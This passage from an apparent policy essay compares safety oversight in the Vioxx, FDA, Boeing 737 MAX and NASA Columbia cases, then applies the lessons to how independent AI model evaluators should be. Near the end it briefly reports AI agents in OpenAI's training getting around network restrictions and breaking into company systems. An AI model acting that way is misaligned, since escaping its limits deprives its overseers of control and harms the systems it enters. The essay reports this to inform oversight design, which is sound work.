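Compliance is a different job from drug safety. A compliance officer checks whether sales representatives have bribed doctors or made illegal claims, while a drug safety physician checks whether the product harms patients. A company can obey every marketing rule and still fail to find out that its drug damages people's livers. The American rule is therefore a precedent for AI developers only by analogy. Regulators thought lawyers could silence one kind of internal critic, the compliance officer, if they controlled that person's work. They made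 companies change the reporting line but did not measure whether the change reduced wrongdoing.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had designed it to relieve arthritis with less stomach damage than older drugs, and tested that advantage in a trial called VIGOR. Half of the trial's 8,076 patients took Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. When the results arrived in March 2000, the Vioxx group had suffered about half as many serious stomach and gut problems as the naproxen group, but more heart attacks.

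Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues that month that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there". In public, Merck said that naproxen had probably protected the patients who took it, much as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. But the complete figures were 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin usually prevents well under half. With such small numbers, chance could have widened the gap. Scolnick later testified that comparisons of Vioxx with a placebo had changed his mind.

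The article on VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", because at least two of the authors had known about the other three heart attacks months before publication. Merck replied that those three had occurred after the analysis's cut-off date. The editors later found that the cut-off for heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, which favoured Vioxx on both measures.

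Merck's marketers knew about the heart attacks too. In February 2001, after FDA advisers had discussed VIGOR, Merck told its sales representatives not to bring up the trial's results with doctors, according to internal documents that Congressman Henry Waxman released in 2005. If a doctor did, representatives could show a card suggesting that Vioxx patients were much less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than people on other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card relied on studies from before the drug's approval and left VIGOR out. That September the FDA warned Merck that its promotion minimised the trial's heart findings. The label did not include those findings until April 2002.

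Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial called APPROVe compared the drug with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by blood clots affected 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on the placebo.

Lawsuits then gave outside researchers access to Merck's files. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*, examined two trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib) in people with memory problems. In April 2001 Merck's own analysis had counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. A report it sent to the FDA that July showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, using a different method that left out most deaths after patients had stopped taking the pills. The change of method cut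 the apparent excess from about 22 deaths to 12 without anybody falsifying a record.

*Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data* (2009), by Joseph Ross, David Madigan and colleagues, combined Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in the order the data came in. By June 2001, the risk of death or a clot-related problem was 35% higher with the drug, a borderline statistically significant result. By April 2002, it was 39% higher, and chance was an unlikely explanation. Anyone with all the data could have found the increased risk more than two years before Merck withdrew the drug.

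Kevin Hill, Joseph Ross and colleagues reported in *The ADVANTAGE Seeding Trial* (2008) that Merck's marketing division had designed a trial of about 5,500 patients mainly to get family doctors used to prescribing Vioxx. The division also collected and analysed the data, and Merck did not tell the patients, the doctors or the ethics committees about the marketing purpose. In April 2005 Alex Berenson reported in the New York Times that a Merck scientist thought a 73-year-old woman in the trial had probably died of a heart attack. A senior research executive asked him to record the cause as unknown "so we don't raise concerns", and Merck did so.

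Merck denied hiding any risk. It had announced the VIGOR heart results within weeks and sent them to the FDA, and it withdrew the drug soon after a trial clearly showed a heart risk. It also pointed to earlier placebo comparisons that showed no excess of heart attacks. It said it had told the FDA about the deaths in the memory trials too, and that their varied causes did not suggest Vioxx was responsible. Several of the researchers who studied Merck's files had worked as paid experts for people suing it. A former federal judge, John Martin, concluded in 2006 that Merck's executives had acted with integrity, though a committee of Merck's own directors had hired him. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits without admitting fault. Four years later it pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and signed its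 own corporate integrity agreement.

Keeping research out of the marketing division would have prevented a trial like ADVANTAGE, but it would not have changed how Merck explained the VIGOR results. That is because Scolnick ran research, and the executive who preferred "unknown" also worked there. Both had spent years developing the drug. In the memory trials, a duty to give regulators the unfavourable analysis of deaths along with the favourable one would have helped more than any change of manager.

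### The same conflict inside the regulator

The FDA didn't sell Vioxx, but its reporting lines created a similar problem. The doctors who approved a drug also decided what to do if it later appeared dangerous. The safety office could only advise them, so its staff often had to persuade those doctors to change their earlier decision.

The approval office was also much larger. GAO reported that in 2005 it had 715 staff and $110.6 million, compared with 106 staff and $26.9 million for the safety office. Drug companies' fees supplied more than half of the approval office's money and came with deadlines for reviewing new drugs. From 1992 to 2002, the FDA could not spend any of those fees on monitoring drugs after approval, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007). The safety office had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary. In 2004 the approval office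 requested 71% of the safety office's analyses, and safety staff initiated only 7%. Some safety staff said their recommendations went into a "black hole".

In November 2004 David Graham, a safety reviewer at the FDA, told a Senate committee that the agency was incapable of protecting the country against another Vioxx. He had led a study linking high doses of the drug to heart attacks. He testified that managers had pressed him to soften its conclusions, and that the head of the approval office had suggested changing them because the FDA was not considering a warning about high doses. FDA leaders disputed his account and his estimates of how many people Vioxx had harmed.

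GAO documented two occasions when the approval office kept safety staff from presenting their work to outside advisers. In 2002, safety reviewers recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because of liver damage. The approval office thought the reviewers had misclassified some cases, and in March 2003 it presented its own analysis to the advisers instead of theirs. The reviewers may have been wrong, since senior managers in their own office also disagreed with them. The FDA left Arava on sale with stronger warnings.

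The other case concerned antidepressants for children. In February 2004 the approval office did not let an epidemiologist present his finding that the drugs increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, because it considered the work preliminary. Outside experts reclassified the data, and that October the FDA asked for boxed warnings on all antidepressants. The heads of the approval office and of the wider drug centre later said restricting him had been a mistake. Acting sooner would also have had risks. Some later research linked the warnings to less treatment and more suicide attempts among young people, although other researchers dispute that finding.

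The conflict of interest was only one reason the offices disagreed. Most reviewers in the approval office were physicians who trusted randomised trials, while the safety staff worked mainly with case reports and records of ordinary treatment. According to the Institute of Medicine, the reviewers often regarded the safety staff's data as "soft". The head of the approval office argued that his doctors were best placed to weigh a drug's harm against its benefits and the alternatives. A safety office that sees only injuries may recommend withdrawing a drug that some patients badly need.

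### Reform without a separate agency

Some critics wanted a complete separation. In one proposal, reported by Pharmaceutical Executive, an independent board would investigate drug harms as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and the FDA would keep setting the rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does. The FDA replied that its safety officers were already objective enough. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) recommended a milder change, in which safety staff would join the team reviewing each new drug and the two offices would share authority over safety decisions after approval. The institute's committee added that a separate safety centre might become necessary if the reforms fell short, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

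In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers to require safety studies and risk management plans from drug companies, and to fine companies that did not comply. In June 2008 the FDA's approval and safety offices agreed to contribute equally to safety decisions, a principle called Equal Voice, but the approval office kept the final say in most cases. By late 2009 the FDA had transferred only one power to the safety office, the approval of brand names, which matters because pharmacists can confuse drugs with similar names. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) reported that the FDA planned to transfer two more powers but had set no date.

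The safety office did gain resources. Its funding rose from about $31 million in 2006 to $71 million in 2008, and its staff grew from 114 to 193 in little more than a year. GAO questioned 52 experienced employees, and 39 thought the safety office had become more influential since 2006. Several safety staff said they now always got an answer to their recommendations. In the approval office, 14 of 22 said the two offices were equal, while 17 of 30 in the safety office said the approval office still carried more weight. The sample was small and not representative, but it suggests that people with the final say may be less aware of that power than others are.

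By 2012 the FDA had used its new powers to require 385 studies and 65 label changes, according to its own count, reported in Insurance Journal's *Regulators Urged to Monitor Safety Throughout Drug's Lifecycle* (2012). It could require them because it no longer needed the companies' consent, which had little to do with which FDA office made the decision. But in December 2015 GAO auditors reported that the FDA still lacked reliable, easily accessible data on the safety issues and studies it was supposed to track.

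### Thin evidence that separation finds more harm

There is little direct evidence that a separate safety office detects harm sooner, and the comparison with Britain adds little. Britain kept drug approval and monitoring in separate offices, according to the Pink Sheet's *Drug safety monitoring*, and before 1992 it withdrew twice as many drugs as the United States. But the researchers who compared withdrawals attributed the difference mainly to the FDA's slower reviews, which kept more bad drugs off the US market.

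Counting withdrawals before and after a reform is little better. American companies withdrew only 15 drugs for safety reasons between 1985 and 2000, or about one a year. If there were six in the four years after a reform, rather than the expected four, nobody could be confident that the reform had made a difference, because chance alone would produce six or more about one time in five. A rise would also be hard to interpret, since a country withdraws more drugs whether it gets better at detecting danger or worse at approving drugs.

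Separation also cannot make up for poor data. In 2001 the FDA's safety office analysed reports of heart problems among Vioxx users and concluded that they did not show the drug was the cause. Vioxx was used to treat arthritis, and many people with arthritis are old and often have heart attacks anyway. GAO describes this as a general weakness of such reports, which work best for rare conditions with few other causes. A completely independent safety office would have faced the same limitation unless it could demand the trial data or order a new trial.

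The time between a warning and a decision is a more useful measure than the number of withdrawals. For Bextra, the approval office's objections delayed the boxed warning by about five months, and a safety office with the power to act alone could have avoided most of that delay. But the same office could also have acted alone on Arava, against the judgement of its own senior managers.

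## Employees who approve designs for the regulator: Boeing

A European drug company's safety officer answers the regulator's questions, but the regulator decides whether the medicine stays on sale. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets aircraft manufacturers' employees make many of its decisions. The FAA must approve the design of every new American airliner before anyone can sell it, and for more than 50 years it has delegated part of that work to people in the industry. This is called delegated certification. Boeing had about 1,500 employees doing this work in the years around the launch of the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

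Much of the public evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on some 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to be more cautious about its conclusions than about the emails and contracts it quotes.

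### Signing for the government

Suppose Boeing redesigns a cargo door. In outline, approval then takes five steps:

1. Boeing writes a certification plan, which lists the safety rules the door must meet and the test or analysis that will show it meets each one.
2. The FAA decides which items it will judge itself and which it will leave to Boeing's authorised representatives, the employees who act on its behalf.
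3. Boeing's door engineers run the tests and write them up.
4. An authorised representative reads the results and decides whether the door complies. Her signature counts as the FAA's.
5. The FAA reviews some of her work, concentrating in theory on the riskiest items, and issues a type certificate, which approves the aircraft's design.

Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can delegate the inspection for it too. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

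While she is judging the door, the representative is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing still pays and supervises her and decides whether to promote her. She may also have an ordinary engineering job at the company, so she could advise colleagues on a design and rule on it for the government the same day.

Until the 2000s the FAA individually appointed the people who approved designs on its behalf. Even then, many were employed and paid by Boeing, but each had a contact at the FAA who oversaw their work. In 2005 the FAA created a new scheme, fully in force by 2009, under which it authorises companies, and experienced companies appoint their own representatives. Boeing put managers and advisers between its representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to limit the number of questions those engineers received. Regulators from several countries reviewed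 the 737 MAX's certification in 2019 and found that representatives could contact the FAA only to clarify technical points about how to show compliance. They thought this stopped people from raising concerns freely.

The reform therefore changed who chose the representatives and whom they talked to, but not who paid them. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times in 2019 that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. The FAA seldom carried out that threat. In one case it ended a representative's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about him. But engineers who spoke to the FAA every week knew whom to call, and the FAA had some idea of what worried them.

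### A promise to airlines about training

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX updated a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and thousands of pilots already flew the previous version, the 737 NG. Airlines could start flying the MAX right away if those pilots needed only a short computer course, which the FAA calls Level B training, but would have to wait if the pilots needed time in a flight simulator. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots. If two pilots share a four-hour session and the simulator runs 20 hours a day, it can train ten pilots a day, so American would need 420 days to train them all.

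Boeing therefore sought two approvals. The type certificate would let it sell the plane, and the training decision would determine how attractive the plane was to its best customers. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably. It also promised to cover training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator.

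The House Transportation Committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, but it was about $280 million without the 115 planes that Southwest had only an option to buy. The two executives who ran the MAX programme told the committee they were largely unaware of the contract, so it may have had little direct influence on the engineers. They certainly knew the goal, though. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, called Level B a "design objective". Boeing announced in a July 2014 press release that pilots would not need a simulator course, but the FAA did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016.

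Teal and his colleague Keith Leverkuhn said the aim was safety. A pilot who flies an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon is less likely to make a mistake if the two handle alike. They may well have believed this, and it is a good reason to make the planes similar, but it is a weaker argument against simulator training, which helps most where the planes differ.

### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

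The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In June 2013 a Boeing employee warned in a meeting summary that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative approved that approach. Boeing later pointed out that the team had kept the name MCAS, but according to the same record, the team kept it for internal use.

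A group of FAA specialists in Seattle decided how much training pilots would need. In May 2015 the group's manager disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator and listed six systems that might require one. MCAS was not among them. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could also act at low speed and move the tail much further. That same month Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. Nobody told the group about the redesign until after the first crash.

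Forkner may not have known about it in March either. In November 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat.

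The technical pilots were in a poor position to give the FAA a neutral account, whatever Forkner intended. They prepared the manuals and dealt with the training group while working for a company that had already promised customers Level B training. In September 2016 Boeing gave the team an award for helping to develop that training. The next year Forkner persuaded an airline to drop its plan for simulator training. Bloomberg later identified the airline as Lion Air, whose plane was the first to crash. Forkner boasted in a message that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

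### Reporting lines, engineering, schedule and oversight

Engineering errors did the most to cause the crashes. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. When the sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that any pilot would recognise the problem and react within seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Engineers who don't report to a commercial boss can also rely too much on one sensor, but Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training gave its engineers a reason not to dwell on how pilots would cope.

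The FAA was responsible for other failures. Its test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign because they had flown the tests, but they did not tell the training group. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The office that supervised Boeing had only 24 engineers, or one for every 62 authorised representatives, and some of them were new to the job. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour in at least two disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the 787.

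There is less reason to blame pressure in the factory. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, urged Boeing in June 2018 to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept increasing output. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash.

The clearest evidence about reporting lines comes from the authorised representatives, and it concerns their route to the regulator more than their pay. Several representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. His colleagues reviewed the question, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", made small adjustments and did not pass the question on. Neither case shows that anyone kept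 quiet for fear of losing a raise. The representatives seem to have taken a narrow view of their duty, in a system that made it awkward to do more than was required. If they had still had regular contacts at the FAA, one of them might have mentioned either problem in conversation.

### How many representatives felt pressure

Undue pressure here means pressure from an employer that interferes with a judgement an employee makes for the regulator. Boeing surveyed its representatives about it in November 2016, as the MAX neared certification, and a whistleblower gave the results to Congress. Of the more than 520 people who answered, 39% had experienced what they saw as potential undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed several things, including heavy workloads, tight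 schedules and confusion between their two roles.

These figures are worrying but imprecise. If the unit had about 1,500 members at the time, only about a third replied. Some 200 people reported pressure, which would be 14% of the unit if none of the non-respondents had felt any and 79% if all of them had. The true figure is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but people with a grievance may have been keener to answer, or more afraid to. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed to Congress that 97% of respondents understood the process for dealing with undue pressure. That is compatible with the other results, because employees can know how to report a manager and still decide not to.

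Staff at the regulator described something similar. The FAA surveyed all 7,147 people in its aviation safety organisation between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 replied. Among respondents who worked on aircraft certification, 56% believed that outside pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Boeing did not set their pay, but their senior managers cared what Boeing thought, so moving Boeing's representatives onto the FAA's payroll would not have put them beyond the company's influence.

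In 2011 the transport department's inspector general warned that the new delegation scheme had greatly reduced the FAA's part in approving individual representatives. In 2015 his office reported that the FAA had no sound way to decide how many people it needed to supervise manufacturers, and that its inspectors often found paperwork errors rather than serious dangers. In February 2021 the office concluded that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

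### The 2020 law and Boeing's reorganisations

Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions address particular failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that, like MCAS, can alter a plane's flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate its judgement of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
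- Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new representative whom a manufacturer selects.
- Companies may not stop representatives from talking to the FAA, and a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with their work faces a fine.

The law restored part of the old appointment system and let the representatives communicate directly with the regulator again, but manufacturers still paid, supervised and promoted them.

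In 2019 Boeing made all its engineers report up to the chief engineer rather than to the heads of aircraft programmes, and created a safety organisation that reported to both the chief engineer and a new board committee. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer under the chief engineer and separated the management of the delegated unit from design engineers and business units. The next year it added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom representatives could take complaints.

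The 2020 law also required a panel of outside and government experts to examine how well such measures worked. The panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and its unions. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, found that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation but still allowed retaliation, particularly over salary and the order in which the company furloughs employees.

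The new reporting line existed mainly "on paper". Some engineers who acted for the FAA had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Each representative's regular supervisor influenced her pay and career and also took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA. Managers could also end up investigating safety complaints from staff whose raises they decided.

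Some employees told the panel that they did not get the raises they expected after voicing safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. A missing raise is hard to interpret because a manager can always give another reason for it, but a representative who sees a colleague go without one may still conclude that it was retaliation.

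The panel did not publish how many of its interviewees described retaliation. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which could have made them more guarded. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the reforms had worked, Boeing supplied none. The panel's findings are therefore good evidence that the reorganisation was incomplete, but they don't reliably show how common the remaining pressure was.

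Executives' incentives had changed only a little. The board had added product safety to the formula for their annual bonuses, but the panel calculated that it accounted for about 4% of the 2022 award.

### From 2024 to the return of inspections

In September 2024, the FAA said it agreed with all 53 recommendations in the *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, including 44 for Boeing alone, and was tracking each one. By then Boeing was under closer supervision again, because a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight that January.

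The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. It had taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 it returned part of that work, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's representatives issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production and perhaps catch defects before a plane was finished.

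Neither decision shows that pressure on representatives has fallen. The closest thing to a later measurement comes from a letter the FAA sent to Boeing in August 2021, reported by Reuters. In a small sample of the company's representatives, 35% described problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the FAA. The figure in 2016 was 39%, but the questions were different and the second sample was too small for the difference to be meaningful.

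In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a representative to sign off a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the plane did not comply. This happened after the new law and the reorganisation. It is a single incident, and better reporting of pressure would bring more incidents to light even if pressure were falling. To track whether pressure is falling, Boeing could ask its representatives the 2016 questions every year and publish the results, along with the number who replied.

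### Is delegation worth keeping?

In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself instead of delegating some of it. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own planes better than a visiting official can. Regulators around the world delegate for the same reasons, and a committee appointed by the transport secretary recommended in January 2020 that the United States keep doing so.

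Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights. That is strong evidence that the whole system of design, maintenance, training and air traffic control worked. It is weaker evidence for company-managed representatives, because many of those flights were on planes that the FAA had certified before that scheme began. Some of the credit belongs to the older scheme, in which the FAA appointed the representatives itself. The House Transportation Committee noted that two aircraft developed under the newer scheme, the 787 and the MAX, were both later grounded for safety reasons. Two aircraft are too few to condemn the scheme, and some of their faults were unrelated to it.

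The argument from expertise holds only while the regulator knows enough to decide what to delegate and to notice misleading descriptions. The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated them without fully understanding what MCAS did. The realistic alternative to the system that certified the MAX was a better-staffed version of it. Hiring another 50 experienced engineers would have more than tripled the number in the office that supervised Boeing, for a tiny fraction of Elwell's $1.8 billion.

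Greater openness to the regulator has a drawback too. The experts who advised the FAA found that its staff sometimes asked representatives for information beyond their delegated duties, such as problems with suppliers, and recommended that the FAA stop requiring this. Some Boeing employees were already reluctant to talk to representatives about compliance. If engineers come to see a representative as an informer, they may tell her less, and she will then have less to tell the FAA. But a ban on such questions could bring back the narrow view of duty that kept the ten-second test from the FAA. A sensible compromise would let representatives volunteer anything that bears on safety while the FAA takes its other questions to Boeing's management.

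AI developers mostly assess their own models, and no regulator appoints the assessors. A tester who finds that a model could help someone make a weapon usually works for a company that controls her pay, as a Boeing representative does, but without a legal duty to act for the public or an official's approval of her appointment. Boeing's representatives had that duty when they worked on the MAX, and it did not prevent the failures there, so it would be rash to expect testers to resist pressure better without it.

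A government could appoint some of an AI developer's testers as its representatives, but it would need to give them a definite standard to apply. Boeing's representatives compare test results with published rules that apply to every manufacturer, whereas AI testers usually compare them with thresholds that their own company wrote and can change. The government would also need staff who could repeat the more important tests. Without them, its approval would give the company's judgement unearned official authority, whereas readers of a developer's own safety report at least know who wrote it.

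## Access to the builders' work: what separation can cost

Several of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test because they worked for the company that ran it. An FAA inspector would have been freer to object, but he might never have heard of the test. Anyone who wants to separate safety assurance from the people who build a product has to deal with this drawback. The case for keeping testers in the engineering team runs as follows:

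1. Some dangers appear only during development, so testers need to see the work early.
2. Engineers know a lot that they never write down, such as which of their own results they distrust.
3. They share it mainly with colleagues they trust.
4. A separate team loses these advantages, so it finds fewer problems, and managers take its findings less seriously.

Suppose a model has 100 serious problems. Testers in the engineering team find 80 and report 60% of those candidly, and managers act on 75% of the reports, so the company fixes 36. A separate team finds only 50 but reports 90% of them, and managers act on 60% of its reports, so the company fixes 27. The separate team would have to find 67 problems to match the engineering team's result. I invented these figures, and slightly different ones would reverse the result, so the argument depends on how much separation reduces the number of problems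 testers find and the share of reports managers act on.

### Columbia

NASA's space shuttle programme seems at first to support the argument, because its safety staff were nominally separate and missed a fatal danger. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003) reported that the independent accident board also blamed complacency, poor communication and a rush to meet NASA's self-imposed deadlines. Some of these problems dated back to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

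NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. The board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* concluded that this "did not reflect reality". Shuttle safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to analyze them.

The shuttle programme's safety staff had their own offices and titles but little financial or technical independence, because the programme paid for their work and they relied on its engineers for most technical analysis. They could approve what the engineers gave them, or argue in a meeting against people who knew more.

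The safety staff did have early access. During the flight, they attended the meetings where engineers discussed the foam, but they asked few questions. Being close to the decision-makers did not help the worried engineers either. Some wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the programme's managers refused.

The point about unwritten knowledge has better support. Engineers in Houston estimated the damage with a program designed for far smaller debris. The person who ran it had little experience with it and did not consult the colleagues in California who knew it best. A safety office with its own experienced analysts might have caught the mistake, but one without them would have had to trust the result.

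Familiarity also had a drawback. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and those shuttles had always come home. The people who knew this history best had learned to treat foam as a maintenance problem. An outsider who knew less about foam might have been more alarmed by it.

### What NASA changed

The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organisational cause of the accident was "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", Warwick reported in FlightGlobal. The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them for NASA to carry out before the next flight. It warned that its changes would be difficult and "will be internally resisted".

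In November 2003 NASA opened an engineering and safety centre at its Langley site in Virginia. Headquarters pays for it, and it can run its own tests instead of reviewing a programme's paperwork. Its small permanent staff borrows specialists from across the agency, so people who know the hardware can work on an investigation without their usual managers running it.

The board also wanted an independent technical authority, which NASA set up under its chief engineer in 2005. Programme managers who were short of time or money had previously been able to waive technical requirements themselves, but now they had to ask an engineer whose budget they did not control. NASA soon moved most of this authority into the engineering departments of its centres, closer to the daily work but still outside the programmes.

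These reforms did not solve the foam problem. BTW Media recounts that an outside group judged NASA to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 urgent recommendations. The next shuttle shed another large piece of foam in July 2005. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to clear the following flight because of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle landed safely, but that doesn't show the objectors were wrong about the risk.

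Three years earlier, the engineers' doubts about Columbia had reached only the programme's managers. This time, two senior officials outside the programme objected formally, and the head of the agency had to answer them. Their independence got them a hearing, contrary to what the case for integration would lead us to expect, but it did not give them the power to stop the launch.

NASA separates its software checking more completely. The checkers are based in West Virginia and choose what to examine and how. They answer to the agency's safety office rather than to the project, and headquarters funds them. They also read a project's requirements before its developers have finished the code. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as its test of independence for AI evaluators.

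The programme has cost roughly $40 million a year in recent budgets, less than 0.2% of NASA's spending. Its benefit is harder to measure. Counting the defects the checkers report would overstate it, because the developers' own tests would have caught some of them later. Comparing checked projects with unchecked ones doesn't help much either, since NASA sends its checkers to the missions where a software failure would do the most harm. So although the programme shows that a separate team can have early access, it is unclear how many failures the separation prevents.

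### Where assessors sit and who manages them

A company can make separate decisions about where its assessors work and who manages them. The shuttle's safety staff sat in the programme's meetings and depended on its money. The software checkers see a project's work early but answer to somebody else. Government examiners have desks inside the largest American banks, but the regulator decides their pay and promotion. An assessor can also lack both access and independence, if a company moves her away from the engineers and puts her under an executive who has his own reasons to want good news.

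The arguments for integration mainly support having testers sit with the engineers. Reporting to the engineers' manager gives testers little extra access, unless the manager withholds access from people who don't report to him. It may give them some influence, because managers tend to listen to their own staff, but it also gives the manager power over what they report.

AI developers have a strong reason to give assessors early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise during training or internal use. Apollo evaluates AI models for developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but recent events support it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and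 another company, Hugging Face. Testing a model just before its release could not have revealed this.

The same incident shows the limits of access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access, but someone still had to examine the evidence with a different question in mind.

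### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including to how it trains models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. An evaluator with this kind of access works inside the developer but is employed by another organisation.

Anthropic was the first to grant this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that they can use roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams,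 and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model designs.

METR published its first results on 5 November. Its staff had worked for eleven weeks, starting in August, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full time, and had held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

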